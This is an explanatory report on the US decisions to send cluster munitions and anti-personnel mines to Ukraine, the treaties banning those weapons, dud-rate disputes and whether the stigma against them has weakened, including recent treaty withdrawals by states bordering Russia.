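# US transfers of cluster munitions and landmines to Ukraine, and whether stigma against weapons survives war

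## What do the two bans forbid, and how can a ban affect a state that never joined?

In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions for its defence against Russia's invasion, and in November 2024 it approved a supply of anti-personnel mines. Most states have renounced both weapons. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions (the Oslo Convention) bans cluster munitions, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention) bans anti-personnel mines. The United States joined neither treaty, so neither binds it. Supporters of the bans still hoped to restrain it, because a ban that most states share attaches shame, usually called stigma, to a weapon, and that stigma can discourage even states outside the treaty from using the weapon. The transfers to Ukraine tested that stigma in a large war.

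### How the weapons work

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosives called submunitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts the number at from several to more than 600 per weapon. Nearly all fall without guidance, and most are meant to explode on impact. Armies bought cluster munitions in the Cold War to hit tank columns and infantry spread over a wide area. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2023) reports the military argument that one round can destroy many targets, so a smaller force can take on a larger one with fewer guns and aircraft. The American type at issue in Ukraine is the dual-purpose improved conventional munition (DPICM), whose submunitions can pierce armour as well as kill people.

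Some submunitions fail to explode because they land in mud, catch in branches or hit at the wrong angle for the fuze, and they stay live where they land. Estimates of the share that fails, called the dud rate, range from 2 to 5 percent by some manufacturers to 10 to 30 percent by mine clearance specialists, according to the Congressional Research Service. For the submunitions in US artillery shells, historic data show a rate of 6 to 14 percent, according to *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a country profile by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (the Monitor), the research project of the campaigns for the two bans. One common shell, the M483A1, holds 88 submunitions, so at those rates a thousand shells leave roughly 5,000 to 12,000 live duds. In Laos, which the United States bombed in the 1960s and 1970s, the ICRC estimates that 9 to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained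 after the war. They have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

An anti-personnel mine is dangerous in this way by design. It explodes when a person is present, comes near or touches it, whether that person is a soldier or a civilian. Some mines carry a timer. The United States calls a mine non-persistent if it destroys itself after a set period and has a back-up that disables it if the timer fails. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) requires self-destruction within 30 days, and for some models within two or 48 hours, and treats such mines as no long-term hazard. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, disputes that assessment because US stocks date from 1997 or earlier and their failure rates at that age are often unknown. It adds that a mine can kill anyone who sets it off before the timer runs out.

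Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). For cluster munitions, Human Rights Watch (2026) reports at least 1,063 casualties, and 87 percent of those whose status investigators could establish were civilians. Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 of these casualties to attacks and 117 to remnants. During a war, then, most of the harm comes from attacks that scatter submunitions over a wide area, not from the unexploded remnants usually seen as the main danger. A lower dud rate does not reduce the harm from attacks.

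### What the conventions forbid

The core articles of the two treaties are almost identically worded. Each state party to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (the Ottawa text) and the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) (the Oslo text) undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, or to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer it. Transfer covers moving the weapon into or out of a country as well as handing over title and control. Nor may a party assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do what the treaty forbids. Neither treaty allows reservations, the opt-outs that states often attach when they sign. The words "never under any circumstances" also rule out a plea of military necessity, meaning a claim that the weapon is needed to avoid defeat or heavy losses.

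The two conventions define the weapons they ban differently, which matters for the American position. The Ottawa Convention makes no exception for mines with timers, so it bans non-persistent mines too. The Oslo Convention exempts some weapons with submunitions, but a low dud rate alone is not enough. An exempt weapon must meet five conditions: it has fewer than ten submunitions, and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, has an electronic self-destruct mechanism and has a self-deactivating feature.

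A party may leave either treaty by giving six months' notice and a full explanation to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The drafters foresaw that a state under attack would be most tempted to leave, so if a party is at war when the six months run out, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends.

Unlike the older treaty, the Oslo Convention also has an article on states that have not joined. Article 21 obliges parties to urge those states to join, to promote the treaty's norms and to make their "best efforts" to discourage the use of cluster munitions. It also lets parties fight alongside states that might use the weapons, as long as the parties do not use or transfer them, or ask for their use when the choice of munition is theirs alone. American concerns led to that permission. The United States stayed out of the talks, but leaked cables cited by the Monitor show that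 it pressed allies and other states about joint operations during the negotiations.

In July 2023 the United States and Russia had joined neither convention. Ukraine had joined the Ottawa ban on anti-personnel landmines but not the Oslo ban on cluster munitions. China, India, Israel and Pakistan had also refused to join the cluster munition ban, while 23 of NATO's 31 members had joined.

### How a ban reaches an outsider

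Stigma works without formal enforcement, through officials who have to defend a weapon in public, allies who have renounced it, and limits that a government sets for itself so that it can point to them. US policy before 2023 has examples of all three.

On 30 May 2008 negotiators in Dublin adopted the text of the Oslo Convention. Three weeks later Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, signed a new policy on cluster munitions, which Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure* attributed to growing international pressure. Gates rejected a ban, calling a "blanket elimination" "unacceptable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US*, 2008). But the policy barred US forces from using, after 2018, any cluster munition that left more than 1 percent of its submunitions unexploded, with no waivers. Until then a combatant commander, the senior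 officer for a region or function, had to approve any use of the less reliable types. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008), whose title shames the United States by comparing it with its allies, answered that this meant another decade of unrestricted use, and that no failure-rate test would prevent unacceptable harm to civilians.

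Congress went further on exports. Since 2009, spending laws have allowed the sale or transfer of cluster munitions only if no more than 1 percent of the submunitions fail "across the range of intended operational environments". Buyers must also agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets and away from civilians. In 2011 the Pentagon's arms-transfer agency found that only one American submunition passed, the type in the CBU-97B and CBU-105 bombs. These bombs can be exported under the American limit on duds, but the Oslo treaty bans them because each carries ten submunitions, one more than its exemption permits.

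That last export line closed in 2016. After reports that a Saudi-led coalition had used cluster munitions in civilian areas of Yemen, the Obama administration suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. Textron, the only remaining American producer, then stopped making the CBU-105, citing reduced orders and a "political environment" that made sales approvals hard to obtain. No treaty bound Textron or its government, so this is about the best evidence that stigma affected the weapons business in the United States. Allies also influenced where the United States kept its cluster munitions. It removed its stocks from Norway in 2010, and Britain announced that year that no foreign stockpiles remained on its territory. Other hosts were less insistent. Japan's government, according to a leaked cable, thought it could not compel US forces to do anything.

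US forces almost stopped using cluster munitions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Monitor records only one US attack with them after the invasion, in Yemen in 2009. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from stigma, since a military fighting insurgents has few massed formations to target.

The Pentagon's reasoning in 2017 strengthens that doubt, because it gave up a restraint once it saw a military disadvantage in keeping it. On 30 November, thirteen months before the 1 percent rule was due to take effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline. He noted that the old policy dated from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and that potential adversaries had grown stronger since. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DOD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* (2017) includes the passage "We must not lose our qualitative and quantitative competitive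 advantage." Commanders could now use the old stocks in extreme situations, with no date for retiring them. Still, the department did not treat the reversal as routine. Its spokesman called it "a hard choice", as Doubleday (2017) reported in *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*, and new purchases still had to meet the 1 percent standard or carry advanced safety features.

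The United States had abstained every year since 2015 on the UN General Assembly resolution that promotes the Oslo Convention. In November 2019, according to the Monitor, it repeated that it did not accept that the convention "represents an emerging norm". After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a senior US official said that cluster munitions "have no place on the battlefield", but Washington then backed away from the remark.

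US policy on landmines came much closer to the Ottawa Convention, though with a reversal along the way. The United States took full part in the 1997 negotiations but stayed out after the other states overwhelmingly rejected its late amendments, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2014 President Obama ended the production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines, confined their use to the Korean Peninsula and promised to work towards joining the treaty. In January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled that policy and let commanders authorise non-persistent mines without any stated geographic limit. In June 2022 the Biden administration restored the Korea-only rule and added an express pledge not to transfer anti-personnel mines except for mine detection, removal or destruction. It also promised not to assist, encourage or induce anyone outside the Korean context to do what the treaty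 prohibits. That December the National Security Council spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, said in a statement that the administration had aligned US policy outside Korea with the treaty's "key provisions".

The US government therefore held different positions on the two weapons before it sent them to Ukraine. It had always insisted that cluster munitions were legitimate, though it had accepted a reliability standard for them and then loosened it. On mines, it had promised, in nearly the treaty's own words, not to make the kind of transfer it approved in November 2024. The mine decision is the harder test of stigma because the United States had already accepted most of the treaty's ban without joining it.

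### Treaty, custom and norm

A state can break a treaty only if it is a party. The United States had joined neither the Oslo convention on cluster munitions nor the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines, so it broke neither by sending the weapons. Ukraine had not joined Oslo either, so it did not break that treaty by accepting cluster munitions. But it had joined Ottawa, which forbids its parties to acquire anti-personnel mines.

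Customary law consists of unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It can bind a state that signed nothing. Custom needs wider practice and a wider sense of obligation than a treaty's entry into force, which shows only that the parties have agreed among themselves. Several of the largest military powers have withheld both on cluster munitions. The U.S. Institute of Peace therefore went too far in 2023 when it argued that entry into force by itself creates a customary norm for non-signatories. It pointed out that Washington accepts the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as custom without having joined it, but this example rather hurts the argument, because the United States refuses to accept the cluster munitions ban as law. Its denial in 2019 also had a legal use, since many international lawyers hold that a state escapes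 a customary rule if it objects openly and persistently while the rule is forming. Older custom binds everyone, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, so firing cluster munitions into a crowded town can be a crime whoever does it.

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, whether or not the law requires it. A state that breaks a norm while meeting all its legal obligations still faces criticism, loses trust and has to explain itself. *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (2018), a study of the nuclear disarmament norm and the norm against assassination, argues that a norm tied to others inside a regime can withstand more challenges than one that stands alone. The mine and cluster munition bans are each a group of linked norms, with separate rules on use, production, transfer, clearance and help for victims, so the rule on transfer could weaken while the rule on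 use holds.

### Four signs of erosion

Norm erosion is a lasting loss of a norm's influence. A single violation does not establish it, just as one burglary does not show that people no longer object to theft. There are four places to look for evidence of erosion.

The first evidence to consider is who uses, makes and transfers the weapons, and whether that group is growing. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any state party since states adopted the convention in 2008. Non-parties never stopped using them, so further use by non-parties is weaker evidence that the stigma is eroding than a first use by a party would be.

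The reasons a government gives are also evidence of whether it accepts the standard. A government that pleads an emergency, sets conditions and promises to clean up is treating the act as something that needs an excuse, while one that calls the weapon ordinary is rejecting the standard. These reasons have to be compared with what the same government said before, and American officials were calling cluster munitions legitimate weapons long before 2023.

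A government's objection is stronger evidence that the norm still holds when objecting carries a risk, as when an ally criticises a partner it depends on. Silence is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the norm has faded, or only that the government sympathises with Ukraine and would protest if anyone else did the same.

The last signs are imitation and exit, when states cite the precedent, begin to buy or produce the weapon, or leave the treaty. These would be the most serious signs and the hardest to trace to a cause, because a country that borders Russia has reasons to want mines regardless of what the United States does.

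## What did the United States send, and how did it defend the decision?

The Biden administration resisted Ukraine's requests for cluster munitions for months. Ukraine first asked in the second half of 2022, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and its officials were asking publicly by early 2023. In March 2023, senior members of the foreign affairs and armed services committees in both houses of Congress urged the administration to agree. President Biden did so that July. "It took me a while to be convinced to do it," he told CNN, as quoted in PolitiFact's *Cluster munitions, Ukraine and Biden*.

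### The shipments

On 7 July 2023 the administration announced it would send DPICM artillery shells. In *Additional U.S. Security Assistance for Ukraine*, Secretary of State Blinken (2023) included them in an $800 million arms package and called them "highly effective and reliable". Ukraine had the first shells within a week.

The United States sent the next type of cluster munition in secret. In September the Pentagon announced a package with more DPICM shells. Politico later reported that the package also included a cluster version of the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), a ballistic missile. The White House confirmed the delivery on 17 October, the day Ukraine reportedly fired the missiles at two airfields. Each missile has a range of about 100 miles and carries 950 submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munition Transfers Raise Humanitarian Concerns* (2024).

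More shells followed in March and April 2024. A package in September reportedly included a cluster version of the Joint Standoff Weapon, a glide bomb. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists at least seven announced transfers between July 2023 and October 2024, some of them through Germany, which is a party to the Oslo Convention. The real number may well be higher. Between 16 October and 2 December 2024, the State Department sent Congress five letters about further cluster munitions, worth a total of up to $252 million, without describing the weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2026 the United States disclosed plans for another transfer.

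Anti-personnel mines were the last of these weapons the United States decided to send. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin confirmed the decision on 20 November 2024, a day after the Washington Post reported it. *Pentagon Announces a New $725 Million Arms Package for Ukraine* (2024) reports that the Pentagon included a second shipment in an arms package on 2 December.

### Getting round the 1 percent limit

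The Pentagon put the dud rate of the shells for Ukraine at up to 2.35 percent, above the 1 percent export limit in US spending laws. The limit had no waiver clause, according to a Washington Post report cited in Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*.

The administration relied instead on two sections of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Section 506(a)(1) lets a president give away weapons from US stocks in an unforeseen emergency that no other law can meet. Section 614(a)(1) lets a president provide aid regardless of that act, the arms export law or any spending law, after determining that the aid is "important to the security interests of the United States". Biden delegated both powers to Blinken on 7 July. Blinken used the first for the whole package and the second for up to $122 million of assistance. The State Department told Congress in a memorandum that without section 614 the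 spending law would have applied to the DPICM shells.

Congress had therefore written both the limit and the means of overriding it. To override the limit, the administration issued a written determination and gave some public explanation. The override also set aside the spending law's restriction on where buyers may use the weapons. Officials repeated the procedure for later shipments from US stocks.

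On 13 July 2023 the House of Representatives rejected, by 276 votes to 147, an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have banned sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Votes in favour came from 98 Republicans and 49 Democrats. The vote is a poor measure of opposition to the weapon itself, because members could also support the amendment if they opposed arming Ukraine at all. An earlier version, which 19 House Democrats backed in a letter, would have banned transfers to every country, so a vote on it would have been a better measure.

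### The reasons for sending cluster munitions

National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan set out most of the official case on 7 July, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He said Ukraine was firing thousands of artillery rounds a day and the United States could not yet make enough ordinary unitary shells, which carry a single explosive charge. Cluster shells would serve as a "bridge" until production caught up. Sullivan accepted that duds would endanger civilians and said this was why the administration had deferred the decision for as long as it could. But he weighed that danger against the harm to civilians if Russian troops overran Ukrainian positions that had run out of shells.

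Few critics denied the shortage, but Bonnie Docherty argued in Just Security that officials were playing down their own failure to foresee it. Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer and Human Rights Watch researcher, had studied the effects of cluster munitions in Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia. US officers in Iraq in 2003 had given her a similar explanation, that they sometimes fired cluster rockets because they had no other long-range rockets available. In her view, a shortage of alternatives explains the choice but does not make the weapon safer.

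The United States had promised that the measure would be temporary, but the transfers continued. On 11 July Sullivan said the period could last "months", while the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warned that it could last years. Seventeen months later the State Department was still notifying Congress of new transfers. By then the official argument had also changed. In memoranda of April and October 2024, the department told Congress that cluster munitions work better than other ammunition against some targets, reduce the number of shells an army needs and cause less wear on its gun barrels. These are reasons to prefer the weapon even when ordinary shells are plentiful, and a shell shortage alone could not explain the transfers of missiles and glide bombs.

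Sullivan next pointed out that Russia had used cluster munitions since the start of the invasion. By the Pentagon's estimate, it had already scattered tens of millions of submunitions across Ukraine, so, he argued, crews would have to clear the land whatever the United States did. He denied that this amounted to saying "They do it, so we'll do it". Docherty replied that each additional dud endangers whoever finds it and slows clearance. Sullivan's argument is sound only where Ukraine fires into ground that Russian submunitions or mines have already contaminated. Even there, American duds add to the work. Clearance crews cannot safely move them by hand, as Al Vosburgh, a retired army colonel who runs a mine-clearance charity, explained in Oman Observer's *Cluster weapons U.S. is Sending Ukraine often fail to detonate* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times report.

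A third defence rested on Ukraine's consent. Sullivan said Ukraine's elected government had asked for the shells and would fire them on its own territory, so it had every incentive to protect the people living there. This argument is serious because Ukrainians would bear both the risk of the duds and the consequences of losing ground. But the same incentive had not prevented civilian casualties in 2022. Human Rights Watch found that Ukrainian forces had killed at least eight civilians and wounded 15 in and around the Russian-held city of Izium with cluster munitions from their own stocks. A UN commission also reported evidence of civilian harm there. Ukraine denied using the weapons, and Docherty saw no sign that it had investigated.

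The administration also had Ukraine's promises in writing. The agreement is classified, but *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) describes the pledges that Defence Minister Oleksii Reznikov published. Ukraine would not fire the weapons in cities or on Russia's internationally recognised territory, and would use them only where Russian troops were concentrated. It would record where it fired them, prioritise clearing those areas and report to its partners. Ukraine sent Washington a first report that August, listing the number of rounds fired and Russian targets destroyed. Two weeks later, according to the Washington Post, US officials were satisfied.

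These promises are important because attacks cause most cluster munition casualties during a war. Docherty pointed out that they were weaker than the terms for earlier buyers. Saudi Arabia had to agree to keep the weapons out of any area where civilians normally live, but Reznikov's pledge mentioned only cities. It didn't cover villages and small towns, although much of the front runs through farmland. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders also had to rely on Washington's assurance that Ukraine was complying.

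### How many duds?

Finally, the administration said that American shells were far more reliable than Russian ones. Sullivan put the American dud rate at no more than 2.5 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent for Russia's shells. Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense for policy, said five tests between 1998 and 2020 had shown an American rate below 2.35 percent. The Pentagon classified the test data.

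The United States also did not publicly identify the shells. According to Cluster Munition Monitor, congressional briefings pointed to the M864, which holds 72 submunitions, and the older M483A1, which holds 88. The New York Times identified the M864. Before the decision, the Pentagon had said it was considering only newer variants, Defense Daily reported in *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. The M864 is newer and flies farther, but the Times found that it holds the same small grenades as the shells the United States fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The Times reported that, according to the Pentagon's own statements, those grenades have a failure rate of 14 percent or more, compared with a historic range of 6 to 14 percent.

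The difference is large once an army fires shells in quantity:

| Dud rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds from 10,000 M864 shells | Duds from 10,000 M483A1 shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Limit in US spending laws | 7,200 | 8,800 |
| 2.35% | Pentagon's stated maximum | 16,920 | 20,680 |
| 6% | Low end of the historic range | 43,200 | 52,800 |
| 14% | High end of the historic range | 100,800 | 123,200 |

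An M864 shell leaves fewer than two duds on average at the Pentagon's failure rate, and about ten at a rate of 14 percent. Kahl said the United States had "hundreds of thousands" of DPICM rounds available but did not say how many it would send. If Ukraine fired 100,000 M864 shells, they would leave about 169,000 duds at the Pentagon's rate, or just over a million at 14 percent.

None of these rates comes from measurements in Ukraine, but there is good reason to doubt the lowest. Manufacturers and governments once claimed that another submunition, the M85, failed less than 1 percent of the time because it had a self-destruct device. Norwegian and British investigators then examined M85 remnants from combat, chiefly in south Lebanon in 2006, and found a failure rate of about 10 percent. They concluded that common test methods greatly overstate the reliability of submunitions, especially DPICM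 submunitions. Ukraine's front also has plenty of soft soil and vegetation, which make submunitions more likely to fail. The true rate therefore seems likely to be several times the Pentagon's figure. The administration was probably still right that the US weapons would fail less often than Russian ones, since 14 percent is less than half the rate it gave for Russian weapons.

### What the cluster munitions did in the field

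Supporters also saw military advantages in cluster munitions beyond filling a gap. A DPICM shell scatters its submunitions over an area larger than a football field, so gunners can hit dispersed infantry, vehicles and men in trenches without knowing exactly where each target is. Each submunition is weaker than a unitary shell, but fewer rounds can cover the same ground. The Washington Examiner's *Biden relents on cluster munitions for Ukraine. Will ATACMS be next?* described the weapons as a way to clear Russian troops from their trench network, which Ukraine's counteroffensive had to do that summer. Lance Janda, a military historian quoted by PolitiFact, said the submunitions could also set off mines in the attackers' path.

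Attackers were also at risk, because an army that advances over ground it has just shelled has to cross its own duds. A British officer told Docherty that his convoy drove into a field of American submunitions on the first night of the 2003 Iraq invasion. After that campaign, the US Third Infantry Division listed DPICM among the "losers" in a review of its weapons and asked whether it was a Cold War relic.

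There is little evidence from Ukraine of how much the shells helped. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, forecast a "modest" effect at first, according to RUSI's *U.S. Cluster Munitions Arrive in Ukraine, but Impact on Battlefield Remains Unclear* (2023). He expected a larger benefit later in the year, when Ukraine would have much more ammunition than it would otherwise have had. The shells did not produce a quick breakthrough. Two months after they arrived, officials reportedly approved the ATACMS missiles because the counteroffensive was still struggling against Russian lines. Ukraine's reports to Washington counted targets destroyed, but such a count cannot show how many of them ordinary shells would have hit.

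The clearest success came from the missiles, which Ukraine reportedly used on 17 October 2023 to destroy nine helicopters, an ammunition depot and an air defence system at airfields in occupied Berdiansk and Luhansk. Aircraft parked in the open are an ideal target for a weapon that scatters hundreds of explosives, though the missiles' range also mattered. The New York Times reported that the United States had sent about 20 missiles by then, which would have held about 19,000 submunitions. At the 5 to 10 percent failure rate that Human Rights Watch gives for the type, they would leave about 950 to 1,900 duds.

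Civilian harm from the American weapons is even harder to establish. Cluster munitions have killed or wounded more than 1,200 people in Ukraine since 2022, according to an AFP report in Gulfshore Business, but that figure does not measure the harm done by American shells. Russia had been firing cluster munitions for more than sixteen months before they arrived, and has used them far more often than Ukraine. One Russian missile killed at least 58 civilians at Kramatorsk railway station in April 2022, and the deaths at Izium that year also came before the American deliveries. In August 2023 the mayor of Russian-occupied Donetsk accused Ukraine of hitting a university building with cluster munitions, but the accusation does not establish where the weapons came from.

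A low count of civilian casualties during the war would not be very reassuring, because Ukraine promised to fire the shells at troop concentrations in open country, where few civilians remain. Most of the danger from duds will come when farmers and children return.

### The mines

The administration defended sending the mines by pointing to a change in Russian tactics. Austin said in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024) that Russia no longer led its attacks with armoured vehicles. It sent soldiers ahead on foot to prepare the way for the vehicles, and he said Ukraine needed something to slow those soldiers down. Kasapoğlu's expectation in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (2024) that the mines would significantly strengthen Ukraine's defences was, like Watling's estimate for the shells, a prediction.

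Austin also argued that Ukrainian troops were already making their own mines and that the American ones, being non-persistent, were "far safer eventually" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Pentagon would not publicly name the types of mine, but White House officials told campaigners that there were three, according to Landmine Monitor (2024). An ADAM artillery shell scatters 36 mines that throw out tripwires and are meant to destroy themselves after four or 48 hours, depending on the model. The other two systems, Volcano and MOPMS, scatter anti-personnel mines along with larger numbers of anti-vehicle mines.

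A mine that is gone within two days is less of a threat to a farmer ten years later than one that stays live for decades. Landmine Monitor objects to the risks before then and when the mechanism fails. A mine may destroy itself while someone is nearby. Clearance crews must treat every mine left on the ground as live, including those that have deactivated. Because the mines are short-lived, troops must also keep laying new ones to hold the same ground, which increases the number that can fail.

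US forces scattered more than 117,000 such mines in the 1991 Gulf War, but congressional investigators found that commanders had been reluctant to use them, partly because the mines could injure their own troops and hinder their movement. This concern mattered less to Ukraine in late 2024, when it was mainly trying to hold its lines in the east.

The Ottawa Convention, which Ukraine ratified in 2005, bans anti-personnel mines even if they self-destruct. The United States sought an exception for self-destructing mines during the negotiations but did not get one. Ukraine therefore broke the treaty when it accepted the mines, and again each time it used them. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) explains that Ukraine could not have made the delivery lawful by leaving the treaty first, because a withdrawal during the war would take effect only after the fighting ended. Russia's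 heavy use of mines was no defence either, because the ban applies in all circumstances.

Ukraine had violated the treaty before. Human Rights Watch (2024) had documented its use of rocket-fired mines around Izium in 2022, and the treaty also banned the production that Austin described. Ukrainian officials had responded to the earlier reports by promising to study them. This time, according to Meduza's *Pulling at the fine fabric of international humanitarian law* (2024), President Zelensky publicly thanked the United States for the mines.

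Although the United States broke no treaty, it broke its own June 2022 promise not to make such transfers. The administration did not withdraw that promise. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called the mines "a limited exception to the Administration's continuing landmine policy". In Rev's *Pentagon Press Briefing for 11/21/24* (2024), a reporter asked whether the exception needed a presidential waiver, and the Pentagon's spokeswoman referred the question to the White House. The only condition she mentioned was Ukraine's assurance that it would use the mines only on its own territory.

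## Did the transfers weaken the stigma?

The stigma against both weapons is weaker today than in July 2023, most clearly in Washington and in the countries that border Russia. The transfers probably contributed, though Russia's invasion gave those countries a stronger reason to want the weapons. By early 2025, observers had offered four answers to this question, and later events support some better than others.

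### Damage, or a sign of strength?

Campaigners for the bans thought the transfers did damage. Human Rights Watch, in a 2023 commentary written with the Cluster Munition Coalition, reported that the decision shocked many people, some of whom had seen two decades of almost no American use as a slow move towards the Oslo Convention. It also raised concerns about the treaty's own members, at least 35 of which hold that Oslo forbids moving cluster munitions across their territory, while Britain, the Netherlands and a few others disagree. Just Security later reported that munitions from a US base in Germany, which is a party to the treaty, had crossed Germany and Poland on the way to Ukraine. When the US later sent mines, Humanity & Inclusion's *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* called their transfer an "extremely worrying precedent". Bonnie Docherty complained that Ukraine faced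 looser conditions than Saudi Arabia once had, which suggests a further harm, since the next buyer can ask for the same terms.

But Human Rights Watch also saw the uproar as a sign that people understood the dangers of cluster munitions better than before. More than 20 leaders and senior officials commented. The US allies Canada, Germany, Norway and Spain spoke out against cluster munitions, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, pointed out that his country belonged to a treaty that "discourages their use".

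Verdict's *Cluster Mine Transfer* (2023), a series of legal columns, found that the episode showed the stigma's strength more than it damaged it. The United States had put together 41 packages of military aid without cluster munitions, and had persuaded South Korea to supply ammunition so that it could keep holding them back. The series argued that Washington would have agreed much faster if Ukraine had asked before the two bans existed. The delay alone is weak evidence of stigma, because the Biden administration also hesitated for months over tanks and fighter aircraft, which no treaty bans. Washington's apologetic tone is better evidence, because nobody there apologised for the tanks.

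Elvira Rosert, a political scientist who has written a book on the norm against cluster munitions, read the tone the same way in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Black and White* (2023). She thought that by calling the decision "difficult", Biden had acknowledged what other countries expected of the United States, although it had never accepted the legal duty. She argued that norms survive disputes about when they apply much better than disputes about whether they are valid, and she saw no important government disputing the reasons for the ban. If governments treated cluster munitions as a last resort for a country fighting for its existence, she wrote, the debate might even strengthen the stigma. She admitted that wishful thinking might have influenced her.

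*Cluster Mine Transfer* (2023), a later column in Verdict, qualified the hopeful view by arguing that a one-time emergency exception would harm the norm less than an excuse the United States could reuse in later wars. The United States went beyond a one-time exception even in this war. In November 2024, after repeated shipments, the administration let Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles into Russia and then approved sending landmines. Verdict's *The Last Days of the Biden Administration* (2024) described how each change seemed to prepare the way for the next. Officials had cited battlefield conditions to explain the missile decision, and Verdict found no explicit reference to international law or norms in their explanation.

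### Did the norm ever reach states that expect a major war?

Will Wright, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, thought the norm was weaker than campaigners supposed, so the transfers had less to damage. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023), he described a "norm-law gap", in which a law goes further than the people who must apply it think it should. He compared the Oslo Convention to a law in the Australian state of Victoria against flying a kite to the annoyance of others, which he doubted many people there considered wrong. A German officer had told him that he would obey the ban but saw nothing immoral in firing cluster munitions at armoured vehicles far from any town. Wright doubted that the officer would have defended chemical weapons. He wondered whether campaigners had written the ban too hastily, at a time when Europeans thought conventional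 war was over.

Wright conceded that one officer is weak evidence. He also assumed that a state that refuses to sign a ban cannot think it is doing anything wrong. The American record does not fit this. Congress limited exports of a weapon that no treaty barred the United States from selling, and Biden took months to approve the transfer. Rosert's account fits better because she holds that social expectations can extend to states that the law does not bind.

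Verdirame, Grant and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper for the British think tank Policy Exchange, that Europe can no longer safely keep the bans now that Russia threatens it. They urge Britain to review its membership and to support the allies that are leaving. They say European governments gave up the weapons at a time when they felt safe and used their armies mainly for humanitarian missions. The governments also assumed that American stocks would be available in a major war, which is why Oslo lets its members fight alongside states that use cluster munitions. This is the paper's most uncomfortable point for the treaty's supporters, because it suggests that some members renounced cluster munitions while still relying on the United States to use them in their defence.

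The paper's evidence that the weapons work is weaker. It repeats an estimate, from an article for Ukraine's state news agency, that Ukrainian cluster munitions have caused more than 300,000 casualties, but it does not explain how anyone separated those casualties from those caused by drones and ordinary shells. It also blames past harm on irresponsible users. Verdict replies that states agree to total bans because they do not trust one another, or themselves, to protect civilians once the temptation is strong enough. Ukraine's strikes around Izium in 2022 support Verdict's argument.

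### Six withdrawals and an attempted suspension

No state had withdrawn from a humanitarian disarmament treaty before September 2024, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the President of the 12MSP* (2024). Six withdrawals followed within a year. The UN Secretary-General, the treaties' depositary, recorded the dates below.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Took effect |
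|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Oslo (cluster munitions) | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Ottawa (mines) | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Ottawa (mines) | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa (mines) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Geography explains this list very well. Six NATO countries share a land border with Russia. All six belonged to the Ottawa Convention, and only Norway has stayed. Of the six, only Norway and Lithuania had joined the Oslo Convention, and Lithuania left.

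The withdrawals seem to support Wright's suspicion that the bans hold less firmly where a government expects a large land war. They fit less well with his view that governments accepted the mine ban more deeply, which he inferred from the Ottawa treaty's 164 members against 111 for the Oslo treaty on cluster munitions. Ottawa lost five members and Oslo lost one. More of Ottawa's members were likely to leave, because states exposed to such a war had joined it in safer years and then mostly stayed out of Oslo.

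The departing governments explained their exits in different tones. Poland left "with deep regret" but argued that an enemy could exploit its "legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Estonia cited exceptional circumstances and called its exit a limited and proportionate response to Russia's war (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Finland's explanation is a single paragraph that mentions worsening security without naming Russia (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Latvia and Lithuania defended the weapon itself. Latvia wrote that no alternative could replace what mines add to its defences (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Lithuania called mines "important tools for conventional warfare" and listed psychological pressure on enemy troops as one of their benefits (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025).

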